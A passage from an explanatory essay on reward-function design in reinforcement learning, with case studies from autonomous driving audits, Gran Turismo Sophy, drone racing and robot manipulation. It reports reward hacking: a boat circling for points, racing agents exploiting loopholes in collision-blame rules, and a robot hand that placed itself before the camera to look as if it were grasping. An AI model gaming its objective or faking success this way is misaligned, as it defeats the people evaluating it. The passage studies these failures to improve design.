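| Town driving with computed target speeds | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
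| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(The audit's appendix prints −516 for the crash in the crowd. The reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value reproduces the break-even point published a few lines later.)

In the seven rows from the roundabout down, crashing gets a higher reward than parking. In the CARLA paper's reward, for example, each metre towards the destination adds 1 and leaving the lane subtracts 2. Wrecking the car completely subtracts only 0.00002, which the car makes up by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre towards the destination.

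These figures assume, for example, a route of 1 km where the paper gave no length, and they leave out discounting. Different route lengths would change the numbers much more than the ordering. Discounting wouldn't fix the seven rewards, because the crash comes at the end of the drive and so is discounted the most.

The seven reward functions that rank the drives incorrectly give the car a positive reward at every step for driving well, and by the halfway point the total outweighs the crash penalty. The two that rank the drives correctly give nothing for partial progress and penalize time until the car arrives. They are also the only two of the nine without shaping. But nine is a small sample, and the ranking depends on the size of the crash penalty relative to the reward for progress, which has little to do with whether the function also advises the car about lanes.

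### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can rank the crash below the parked car and still be reckless. Suppose that success is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than it would get by parking. To measure this tolerance for risk, Knox and colleagues calculate the **indifference point**, the probability of success p at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

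$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a full trip on a 10 km route earns 100, half the route earns 50 and a crash carries a penalty of 200. A drive that crashes halfway then returns 50 − 200 = −150, and parking returns 0. If p is the probability of finishing the route and every failed trip crashes halfway, driving breaks even with parking when 100p − 150(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. At that rate, five trips include an average of three full routes and two halfway crashes, covering 40 km, so the break-even rate is one crash per 20 km.

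If parking earns nothing and progress earns a steady amount, the break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. Here the penalty is 200 and the reward is 10 per kilometre, so the break-even distance is 20 km.

Human drivers crash far less often than once per 20 km. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), American drivers in their fifties had 315 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 510,000 km. For the reward to favour driving only when the car crashes less than once per 500,000 km, the penalty has to be 10 × 500,000, or 5 million, which is 50,000 times the reward for a successful trip. The CARLA reward, at roughly 1,000 per kilometre, would need a penalty of about 500 million.

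A penalty of five million may be too strict. People in their fifties evidently consider driving well worth the risk at their own crash rate, so the rate at which they would give it up must be higher. Knox and colleagues set rough bounds on that rate using American law, which lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving. Drivers of that age crash about once per 112,000 km. Driving drunk multiplies the risk by an estimated 37, so a drunk driver of that age would crash about once per 3,000 km. These bounds correspond to penalties of about 1.1 million and 30,000 on the example's scale. Even the lower figure is 150 times the penalty of 200.

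None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km. By the rates above, that is about 3,000 times the teenager's crash rate, although Knox and colleagues put the ratio at 2,000. The intersection reward breaks even at one crash per 110 metres, or about five successful crossings for each collision. The other seven have no break-even point, because they favour driving even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

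The task is difficult partly because designers have no common unit for a kilometre of progress and a collision. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, since governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. In the AAA Foundation's data, about one in 250 crashes involving drivers in their fifties is fatal, so deaths would add at least $46,000 to the average cost of a crash, before any injuries or repairs. A designer could compare this with what passengers pay per kilometre.

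### Why designers keep the penalty small

Large penalties can stop an agent from learning to drive at all. Suppose an agent early in training crashes once per kilometre, and it receives a reward of 10 per kilometre and a penalty of 5 million per crash. The best policy it knows is to stay parked, so it never gets the practice it needs to drive safely.

Driving agents do get stuck at a standstill, though in the clearest examples this is because the reward makes stopping optimal. In *DriveMind* (2025), comparison agents whose only reward term was a collision penalty ended up at nearly zero speed, since moving earned them nothing and risked the penalty. With a large collision penalty and a reward for progress, driving safely would score higher than staying parked, but the agent may never learn to do it.

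Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) designed the reward in *CaRL* with this danger in mind. Their simulated car earns up to 100 for completing its route. A collision ends the run and subtracts just 1, because they didn't want to penalise the agent early in training for starting to drive.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. They also argue that how large a penalty a learner can train under depends on its current skill, but the definition of a good drive shouldn't. By the shortcut above, a car in the example that crashes once per 50 km still gains by driving as long as the penalty is below 500, while one that crashes once per 5,000 km still gains with a penalty of nearly 50,000. The smaller penalties are temporary, so they don't change which policies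 are best under the final reward.

This seems right in principle, but the audit didn't test it and lists such a test as future work. In practice, one problem is that crashes become rare as the penalty grows. A car as safe as a driver in their fifties has to drive 500,000 km to produce one crash to learn from. Simulation can supply that distance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that GigaFlow, a system whose simulated cars learn by driving among one another, covers 1.6 billion km in ten days of training. At that crash rate, this would still include about 3,200 crashes.

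Training code often clips rewards, limiting them to a fixed range to keep learning stable. Knox's slides give the example of a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving. If the code clips everything to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to 1, the same size as the reward for arriving. Anyone who audits the written formula without reading the training code would misjudge this tradeoff.

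### Two recent racing rewards

The same checks work on rewards published after the audit. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, trained a racing drone to fly through gates using only camera images. The drone earns 1 for each metre closer to the next gate and 10 for passing through a gate, and loses 4 for a collision. Leaving aside a small penalty on fast rotation, a drone that passes one gate and then crashes earns at least 6, while one that never takes off earns 0. Even a drone that flies 5 metres towards the first gate and then crashes earns 1, and at its top speed of 9 metres per second it covers those 5 metres in just over half a second.

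So the reward fails the check on preference order, like most of the driving rewards. The team did use the remedy that Knox and colleagues recommend, but for a different term, the penalty on rotation, which starts at zero and rises once the agent's total reward passes 50. The trained policy flew a real drone around a figure-of-eight track, using computer-rendered images instead of a camera feed.

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, trained an agent for a car one-tenth of full size. A conventional steering rule aims the car at a point some distance ahead on a precomputed racing line. The agent chooses that distance, called the lookahead, and how sharply the car steers towards the point. Its reward has eleven terms. Four concern results: speed, progress, collisions and a penalty for going slowly. The other seven are heuristics:

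- two penalties for departing from a "teacher" formula, one for the lookahead and one for the steering
- two penalties for changing those settings abruptly
- a penalty for being in a bend
- a penalty for looking far ahead in a bend
- a bonus for shortening the lookahead before a bend

Two of the seven heuristics have a weight of zero, so five of the nine active terms are heuristics. Someone who values smooth driving for its own sake might count one of the five as a result instead. Three of the four result terms (speed, progress and not going slowly) measure roughly the same thing.

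The comparison with a parked car doesn't apply here, because the car's speed follows a precomputed profile and the agent can't choose to park. The collision penalty of 10 is still small, since the car earns that much in a single step at 5.6 metres per second. Raising the penalty to millions would help only up to a point, because the code clips each step's reward to a minimum of −30.

The agent trained with this reward still drove fast. On a real track, with the same speed limit for every controller, it averaged 9.46 seconds per lap, against 9.72 for a hand-written rule that sets the lookahead from speed alone. The difference is about the size of the variation between laps. The teacher formula in the reward also takes bends into account, but none of the five controllers in the comparison used it directly, so the results don't show how much the agent improved on it.

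Reporting has improved somewhat since the audit. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel publish every weight, the discount factor and the clipping limits. Their companion paper, *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026), uses a seven-term reward with a similar teacher formula, which they describe as a shaping signal.

A racing simulator can tolerate a reward that would be unacceptable on a road, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and requires only a restart. Staying parked is also worth much less in a race, where a car that never starts does no better than one that crashes on the last lap, than on a road, where the passenger can take a train instead. Knox and colleagues exempt the racing game's reward from real-world safety standards because its task was presented as a video game. The case for that exemption weakens once the policy controls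 a physical machine or races near people, because the policy learned which risks to take in a setting where crashes hurt nobody.

### What the written formula cannot show

The reward in CaRL fails the check on preference order because a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while parking earns 0. Yet the trained car collided less than the two other reinforcement-learning planners that Jaeger and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. Its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 and 2.55 for the others.

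The explicit penalty for a crash is only 1, but a crash also ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. An agent that can usually finish gives up about 51 points by crashing halfway, which is a strong reason to be careful. The comparison with parking matters when the car can't expect to arrive safely, for example in thick fog. Human drivers sometimes stay at home in such weather, but this reward would favour setting out. A benchmark on which every car has to drive doesn't test for this preference.

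The effect of a reward also depends on the training algorithm, so an auditor cannot always tell from the formulas which of two rewards will work better. Jaeger and colleagues compared their simpler reward with an older dense one that also rewarded the car for matching a target speed, position and heading. They scored the trained cars on route completion, reduced for each infraction. With a batch of 256 samples per policy update, the dense reward scored 34 points and the simpler one 21. With 1,024 samples, the dense reward fell to 2 and the simpler one rose to 38. Cars trained on the dense reward stood still on many routes, where they continued to collect reward for position and heading.

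Some cars trained on the dense reward also learned to wait at green lights. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward there, and lights in that simulator stay red for a long time. An auditor who thought to compare the rewards for waiting and driving on could have found this loophole on paper, but watching the car made it obvious. Similarly, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that trained cars exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and ignored stop signs.

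Other failures come from the training environment. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares a simple reward, covering only the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with a complex one that adds terms for comfort and lane position. Cars trained on either reward rarely caused collisions among cars like themselves, but they drove less safely among cars controlled by a standard rule-based driving model. Their designers could have corrected every weight in the reward without discovering that the cars had learned to rely on other cars driving the way they did.

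## Case reports from autonomous racing

The boat mentioned earlier was an agent that OpenAI trained to play the game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. Most players try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if they can, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there instead of finishing the race, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

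OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed that players who scored high would also finish the race. The assumption is reasonable for human players, who want to finish anyway.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That describes the circling correctly, but making the targets potential-based would not have been enough to fix it. If the targets were the only source of score, finishing the race earned no reward, and the change would have stopped the circling only by making every policy equally good. In that case, the designers first needed to add a reward for the race itself.

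OpenAI also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour. The engineers who built Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that beat some of the world's best players in 2021, used human feedback throughout. They repeatedly watched the agent, asked expert drivers about it and rewrote its reward, and they published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

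### Driving alone

Sony AI trained an agent called Sophy to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation game with realistic physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for every term in Sophy's reward. Sophy chooses its steering and throttle or brake ten times a second, and its discount factor of 0.9896 gives a horizon of about ten seconds.

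| Term | How the code computes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centreline, or zero while the car is off course | Driving fast |
| Off course | Minus time off course × speed squared | Preventing corner cutting |
| Wall | Minus time touching a wall × speed squared | Keeping the car off the walls |
| Tyre slip | Minus a measure of how far each tyre slides away from where it points | Learning to control the car |
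| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative when the car loses ground | Overtaking and defending |
| Any collision | Minus 1 at any step with contact between cars | Avoiding all contact |
| Rear end | Minus the squared difference in velocity, when Sophy hits a car ahead | Avoiding the commonest serious offence |
| Unsporting collision | Minus 1 for contact that looks like Sophy's fault | Avoiding clear offences on the fastest track |

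The code multiplies each reward term by a hand-tuned weight and adds the results. The weights differ between the three tracks Sophy raced on: Seaside, Maggiore and Sarthe, a copy of the Le Mans circuit where cars exceed 300 km/h.

The first four terms concern a car alone on the track. The wall penalty came from earlier trial and error. When Fuchs and colleagues rewarded only progress, their car ground along the wall in sharp bends rather than braking. They added a fixed penalty for touching a wall, but the agent ignored it when it was weak and braked to a standstill when it was strong. Making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed solved the problem.

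A likely reason is that a fixed penalty is the same at 30 km/h as at 200, so an agent that cannot yet avoid the wall gains nothing from hitting it more slowly. With the squared penalty, halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the agent gets more reward if it brakes. Fuchs and colleagues instead justify the squared form by the energy a car loses in an impact. They also trace the need for any wall penalty to the discount factor, which makes an agent undervalue the benefits of braking. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* penalises contact for another reason, to stop the car from using walls to change direction quickly.

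Preventing corner cutting required two measures. The first sets the progress reward to zero while three or more tyres are out of bounds, but the agent may still gain by cutting. Suppose a chicane is 100 metres long and takes three seconds on the track but one second across the grass. The agent loses 100 metres of reward by cutting it, but at 60 metres per second it can earn another 120 metres in the two seconds it saves. The second measure, an off-course penalty, removes the remaining gain. At Sarthe, squaring the speed would have made this penalty enormous, so Wurman and colleagues used plain speed and doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes.

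Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) compares agents trained with and without a penalty for going off course. On Maggiore, the car trained with the full reward averaged 114.47 seconds per lap and stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps. Without the penalty, it averaged 115.07 seconds and only 90% of its laps were clean. At Sarthe, illegal shortcuts did make the car faster, but they would have incurred 28 seconds in penalties imposed by the game.

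The same experiment tested a fixed penalty for every time step, the reward that textbooks recommend for finishing quickly. This penalty expresses the goal of a fast lap more directly than a reward for metres gained, but agents trained on it took over 130 seconds per lap.

The tyre-slip penalty is the clearest case of shaping in the list. Sony AI says the other three terms should be sufficient and this one speeds up learning. The penalty isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and a driver who slides a little may sometimes be faster. Wurman and colleagues left it out at Sarthe.

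With these terms, Sophy learned to get round a track within hours and to beat 95% of the human players in a reference dataset within a day or two. It then trained for at least nine more days to take the last tenths of a second off its lap times. In July 2021, three top players each tried to beat its lap time on one track, and Sophy won by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

### A reason to overtake

With only the progress reward, Sophy learned to follow a fast opponent. A car 20 metres behind another at the same speed covers as many metres per step, so it gets the same reward as the car in front. Overtaking would add a few metres and risk a crash.

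The passing term gives the agent a reason to take that risk. It comes from *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which used a reward based on the change in distance between the agent's car and each nearby opponent. That agent overtook five cars in less time than an expert human player but hit other cars and walls more often. Sophy's version counts opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Closing the gap to an opponent ahead from 15 metres to 10 adds 5 to the reward, before weighting, and falling back again subtracts 5.

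Wurman and colleagues made the term symmetric because, if only gains counted, an agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by passing a car, letting it go by and passing it again. The table gives the discounted value of several tactics, assuming for simplicity that each pass gains 10 metres in a single step and being passed loses the same 10 metres.

| Tactic | If only gains count | If losses count too |
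|---|---|---|
| Pass now and stay ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Pass and lose the place in turn, every five seconds, forever | 15.4 | 6.3 |
| Pass now, lose the place for good after five seconds | 10 | 4.1 |
| Follow for ten seconds, then pass and stay ahead | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follow forever | 0 | 0 |

The symmetric term penalizes being overtaken as much as it rewards overtaking, so looping earns less reward than passing once and staying ahead. It also gives Sophy an incentive to defend its position.

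The passing reward made a large difference in team races. Wurman and colleagues raced four copies of a newly trained agent against four copies of a slightly weaker version of Sophy, with 39 points available per race. Agents trained on the full system averaged 19.73 points. Without the passing reward, the average fell to 14.88. Removing the practice sessions for slipstreaming (following a car closely to reduce air resistance, then pulling out to pass) reduced it only to 18.57.

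But the table also shows a weakness of the symmetric term. A pass that lasts five seconds is worth slightly more than a permanent pass made ten seconds later, though a racing driver would usually prefer the permanent one. This calculation leaves out the rest of the reward, but Sophy did tend to pass too early. Wurman and colleagues report that it took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes with enough road left for the opponent to pass back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, when it could have waited and driven past.

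A referee quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File* noticed that three Sophy cars running close together in the July race at Seaside fell behind the rest until one broke free. The referee, who works on full-size automated race cars, suspected that they were slowing one another with badly timed attempts to pass. An experienced driver, he wrote, would often follow the car ahead to catch up with the pack, and the passing reward covers too short a period for Sophy to learn this. The designers had corrected the agent's tendency to follow other cars too much, and the correction may have made it follow them too little.

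### Three versions of the collision penalty

Racing's rules about contact are vague, and slight contact is common and accepted. Human judges called stewards review each incident and decide whether a driver deserves a penalty, partly by considering what happened to the other car afterwards. The game reported to Sophy only that contact had occurred. Basing the reward on stewards' decisions would have required someone to judge contacts throughout training, and training a single time-trial agent took more than 45,000 hours of driving.

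The engineers first penalised every contact. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes tests of these agents against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agents sometimes braked near other cars for no good reason, or gave way when an opponent approached, which human champions would soon have learned to exploit. The penalty applied even when the other driver caused the collision, so the agent could reduce it only by keeping its distance. To see the effect more clearly, the engineers trained an agent with a very large penalty. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove round the track alone.

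The team designed the second version to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. They considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to identify which car was to blame, but they had too few. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several sets of rules, and each time the trained agents found ways to hit opponents without triggering the penalty.

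The team discovered how bad this was just over a week before the first public race. In a test against Polyphony Digital's best drivers, the agents pushed cars out of the way and blocked aggressively. The drivers said such agents would be thrown out of the real event for poor sportsmanship.

In the remaining week the team adopted the third version. It has a small penalty for any contact, whoever is at fault, and adds larger penalties for clear offences. One applies when Sophy runs into the back of another car, and grows with the square of the difference in velocity. The other, used only at Sarthe, applies when Sophy rear-ends a car, sideswipes one on a straight, or collides with one in a bend, unless the collision started with an opponent hitting Sophy from behind. Raising the penalty for any contact had again made the agent timid at Sarthe.

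The last of these penalties is a hand-written rule about blame, much like the rules that had failed. But an agent that finds a loophole in this rule avoids only the extra penalty, whereas before it avoided any penalty for the collision. The tradeoff is that Sophy is also penalized for some collisions it didn't cause. When it runs into the back of another car at Sarthe, all three penalties apply, and this double counting is deliberate.

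Tests on the finished system support the design. As Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty, agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged all of the agents with reduced penalties much too unsportsmanlike.

The small penalty for any contact punished the same events as the first version's penalty, but it did not make the agent timid again. Sony AI gives two reasons, and neither concerns the reward. One is that the agent had become a better driver. It had larger neural networks, an improved training algorithm, more varied practice and better information about where the other cars were. An agent that can drive close to others without touching them rarely incurs a penalty for contact. The penalty in the final version was also small, and Sony AI doesn't separate the effect of its size from the effect of better driving.

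The second reason is the choice of opponents in training, which changed how agents behaved even though the racing task was the same. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers met too little variety, and they caused many collisions when they raced Sophy. Agents that practised against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash whatever they did, so they kept away from other cars and lost. Agents that practised against a mixture of built-in drivers and earlier agents, which the team had picked for good behaviour, did best.

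Copies of Sophy also made poor training opponents. A human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against itself has not encountered this, so it hits the car in front and gets the penalty. Unlike in chess, where an opponent's mistake always helps, a mistake in racing can make the other driver lose.

### A defeat and a rematch

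Four copies of Sophy raced four of Japan's best players on 2 July 2021. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, with double points at Sarthe. Sophy led 40–38 after the first two tracks, but the humans took the first two places at Sarthe and won overall by 86 to 70. The new collision penalty worked reasonably well, as the agents received two infractions and a warning and the humans received one infraction.

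The explanation for the defeat in Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) has little to do with the reward. One Sophy car spun off because it used two policies, one for driving alone and one for traffic, and the software switched between them mid-bend. The second policy couldn't handle a car going that fast on that line.

Other cars drove too slowly whenever an opponent was some way ahead. In training, the agents had rarely encountered an opponent between 30 and 75 metres ahead, and they had come to rely on a crude signal that a car was somewhere in front, so they drove as if it were close. The car that had spun, alone at the back, then set the fastest lap of the night.

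On the last lap, one Sophy car passed the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka to take second place, then braked as he attacked and let him back through. Judging by the training records, Sophy had never learned what to do in this situation because none of its practice opponents had been fast enough to pass it back. Without those records, an engineer might have mistaken the braking for the old timidity and cut the collision penalty.

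Over the next 111 days, the engineers combined the two policies into one with a deeper network, removed the crude signal, added practice at catching distant cars, and trained stronger opponents. Wurman and colleagues also mention small changes to the rewards. In the rematch on 21 October, against the same four players, Sophy won by 104 to 52 and took the first two places in every race. It received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

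A team that believed the reward was the only thing to adjust could have spent the 111 days making Sophy more aggressive. That might have won back second place from Yamanaka, but it might also have brought back the agents that pushed human drivers off the road.

### Choosing which agent to race

Sophy's policy kept changing even after its average performance had stopped improving, getting slightly better at slipstreaming one day and slightly worse at a chicane the next. The software saved thousands of policies at regular intervals during training, and the engineers had to choose among them.

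The team first raced the policies against other AI agents and kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time, collisions and leaving the track. It then tested these policies on particular skills, such as starting a race and using the slipstream. After the July defeat, the tests also covered slowing down unnecessarily and braking under attack. A committee studied the scores, plots and videos and picked the policies that seemed competitive and well behaved. Those policies raced one another in a tournament. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the best of them, and the team took the drivers' opinions into account.

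The start at Sarthe was too chaotic for ordinary policy selection to solve. Eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a chicane. Eight Sophys might get through smoothly, but humans and Sophys together always bumped. The team tried many versions of the reward before the test drivers accepted a resulting policy for the start. In October, Sophy used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The Sophy car in first position still collided with a human in the first chicane and dropped to last, but it went on to win the race.

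Selection therefore helped specify the objective. Two policies trained on the same reward function could differ in ways that barely affected their reward but that a test driver noticed at once. The committee could reject an agent for driving unpleasantly without writing a formula for unpleasantness. This is useful when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, but it only works if training produces some acceptable policies. In the week before the July race, the team had to change the reward because it couldn't pick better-behaved agents from the ones it had.

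Human selection also makes it harder to judge the reward from the race results. Another Nature referee called the selection process crucial to the system's success and complained that it was hidden in the draft's methods section.

### How much one success proves

Sophy's victory shows that a hand-written sum of dense reward terms can train an agent to race at champion level while keeping its contact with other cars roughly within human norms. Before 2021 it was reasonable to doubt this, because the rules of sportsmanship are so vague.

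The rematch doesn't prove that the reward caused the win, since the team changed the network, the inputs, the practice sessions and the opponents after the defeat. The tests that removed one component at a time are better evidence because they held the rest fixed. They still favor the finished design, because the engineers had tuned the other weights with every term present, so a reward missing one term never got the same tuning. The tests also used few training runs. Wurman and colleagues averaged the time-trial comparisons over five, after a referee objected that three were too few.

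An engineer also can't estimate how often the method works from published successes, because a team that revised its reward for two years and gave up probably wouldn't write a paper about it. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the reward as the product of years of iterative design. The Sophy team also had resources that few others have, including access to more than 1,000 PlayStations and professional players willing to test its agents.

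Reward formulas other than Sophy's can also work. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents competitive with Sophy using rewards written by AI models.

A later agent offers some evidence that the main reward terms are useful beyond the original system. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained a car to race using a camera image and its own motion sensors, without Sophy's exact information about the track and the other cars. They kept the terms for progress and passing, the penalties for leaving the track and hitting walls, and two of the three collision penalties. They dropped tyre slip and the unsporting-collision rule, and added two penalties for jerky steering.

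The published weights show how the terms trade off. Each metre gained on an opponent earns 3 points, so going from 40 metres behind a car to 20 metres ahead of it earns 180. An agent loses 6 points for each step of contact, plus an amount that depends on the difference in speed. On paper, the contact penalty is low, since at equal speeds an agent could lean on the other car for three seconds before losing the points it earned from the pass.

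Lee and colleagues chose each final policy by taking the one with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in collisions than a human champion did in their worst attempt. Each policy then ran 500 races, starting last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. On a narrow Tokyo track, the agent won by a larger margin than both the champion and a version of Sophy trained against the same built-in drivers. At Spa, its margin matched Sophy's and exceeded the champion's.

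At Sarthe, the agent beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than he did. The small penalty for contact may have contributed. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the contact to the randomness of the crowded first corner, and note that Sophy, which had exact information about other cars, had fewer collisions there. They didn't test removing any reward term, or race the agent against humans, whose reactions to being bumped had caused trouble for Sophy's designers. The reward did transfer to a new kind of agent in the same game, which is encouraging, but the team included several of Sophy's designers, so this isn't an independent replication.

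### Telling a drone where to go or how to fly

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) used racing drones for a more controlled test of how much the objective matters. It compared reinforcement learning with optimal control, which calculates the best commands from a mathematical model of the drone. The task was to fly through a series of gates in the shortest time.

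Computing the fastest possible flight takes hours, too long to do in the air, so engineers compute a fast trajectory in advance. A controller then tries to match the drone's planned position at each moment. A more flexible method plans only a path and lets the controller choose the timing. Reinforcement learning needs neither a planned trajectory nor a planned path. Song, Romero and colleagues rewarded their agent at each step for getting closer to the centre of the next gate.

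All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Tested on | Tracking a trajectory | Following a path | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| A more realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| A real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

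The planned trajectory was fastest as long as the drone behaved exactly as the plan assumed. It constantly used all the available thrust, so the controller had none left to correct small errors. When the real drone tried to follow it, the drone crashed immediately after launch. In earlier work, engineers had made trajectory tracking reliable by planning for less thrust than the drone could deliver, but the lap then took 6.12 seconds.

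Reinforcement learning might have won because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective, so the team tested the two explanations separately. In one experiment, they gave the learner the same tracking objective as the conventional controller. The learner followed the trajectory less accurately, and both failed in the realistic simulator. In another, they used the same learning algorithm to train two agents, rewarding one for tracking the trajectory and the other for progress towards the gates. They left out the random variation in the drone's physics that can make learned policies more robust. The agent rewarded for tracking still failed in the realistic simulator, while the one rewarded for progress got through every gate.

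Song, Romero and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it can optimise a better objective that optimal control cannot handle. The evidence is strong within this task, since only the reward differed between the last two agents. The experiment also supports Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what the agent should achieve, not how it should do so. A reward for tracking a trajectory specifies how to fly in about as much detail as possible. When the real drone differed from the model, the trajectory was wrong, but the agent still earned reward for following it.

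But the better reward was still a hand-written, dense proxy. It gives credit for metres gained towards a gate, subtracts a small penalty for fast rotation and 10 for a crash, and adds 10 for finishing. Song, Romero and colleagues say it optimises the task directly, although they also list it among three proxies for minimum time. The reward leaves the agent free to choose its own line through the gates, and if it comes out of a bend too wide, it can aim for the next gate from where it is.

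A policy trained this way and run on a more powerful drone set faster laps than three professional pilots, two of them international champions, who had practised on the track for a week. The contest was a series of time trials, so nobody had to overtake, and a motion-capture system gave the drone almost perfect information about its position.

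## Case reports from walking and grasping robots

A four-legged robot typically has twelve motors, and many ways of coordinating them can earn a high reward without looking much like walking. Walking and grasping robots can also damage themselves, so their rewards tend to contain many penalties. The best-known failures come from rewards that measured the wrong thing, but engineers also describe cases where the penalties make doing nothing score higher than attempting the task.

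### Rewards that measured the wrong thing

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A Danish article about the project, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), reports that the agent learned to balance with only a punishment for falling over, and could stay up for 1,000 seconds after about 500 falls. This sparse signal was enough because a beginner falls within seconds of a mistake.

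A distant goal gives no such early signal, so the researchers added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, each lap earned reward for 40 metres of progress towards a distant goal, then took the bicycle 40 metres back without penalty. The potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues proposed a year later would have subtracted that reward on the return half.

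In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robotic arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The team added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and lifting it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report that one version of the lifting reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the brick over instead of picking it up.

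Another version of the agent held the brick without stacking it, because the reward for holding would stop before the reward for stacking began. The published weights give 0.25 per step for a lifted brick and 1 per step for a finished stack. Suppose that 100 steps remain, that placing the brick takes 10 steps without reward, and that a failed attempt earns nothing. Holding the brick earns 25 and a successful stack earns 90, so trying to stack is the better choice only if it works at least 28% of the time. An agent early in training succeeds less often than that, so it learns to keep holding the brick, although a skilled agent would earn more than three times as much by stacking.

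The team's final reward also rises as the held brick approaches its destination. Of the four rewards compared, only this one taught the arm the whole task when both bricks started on the table.

A learned reward can measure the wrong thing too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained this way to grasp an object. It instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

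More comparisons of the same kind might not have helped, because the judges couldn't see enough to detect the trick, and a network that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded it. The method did well on tasks where a video shows everything that matters. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip worked but looked much clumsier.

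These cases have become famous partly because they are funny to watch. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. The collection shows how these failures happen but not how often, because nobody counted the rewards that worked. It is also more likely to include failures that look absurd on video than less visible ones, such as a robot that walks acceptably but wears out its knees.

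### Penalties that make it better to do nothing

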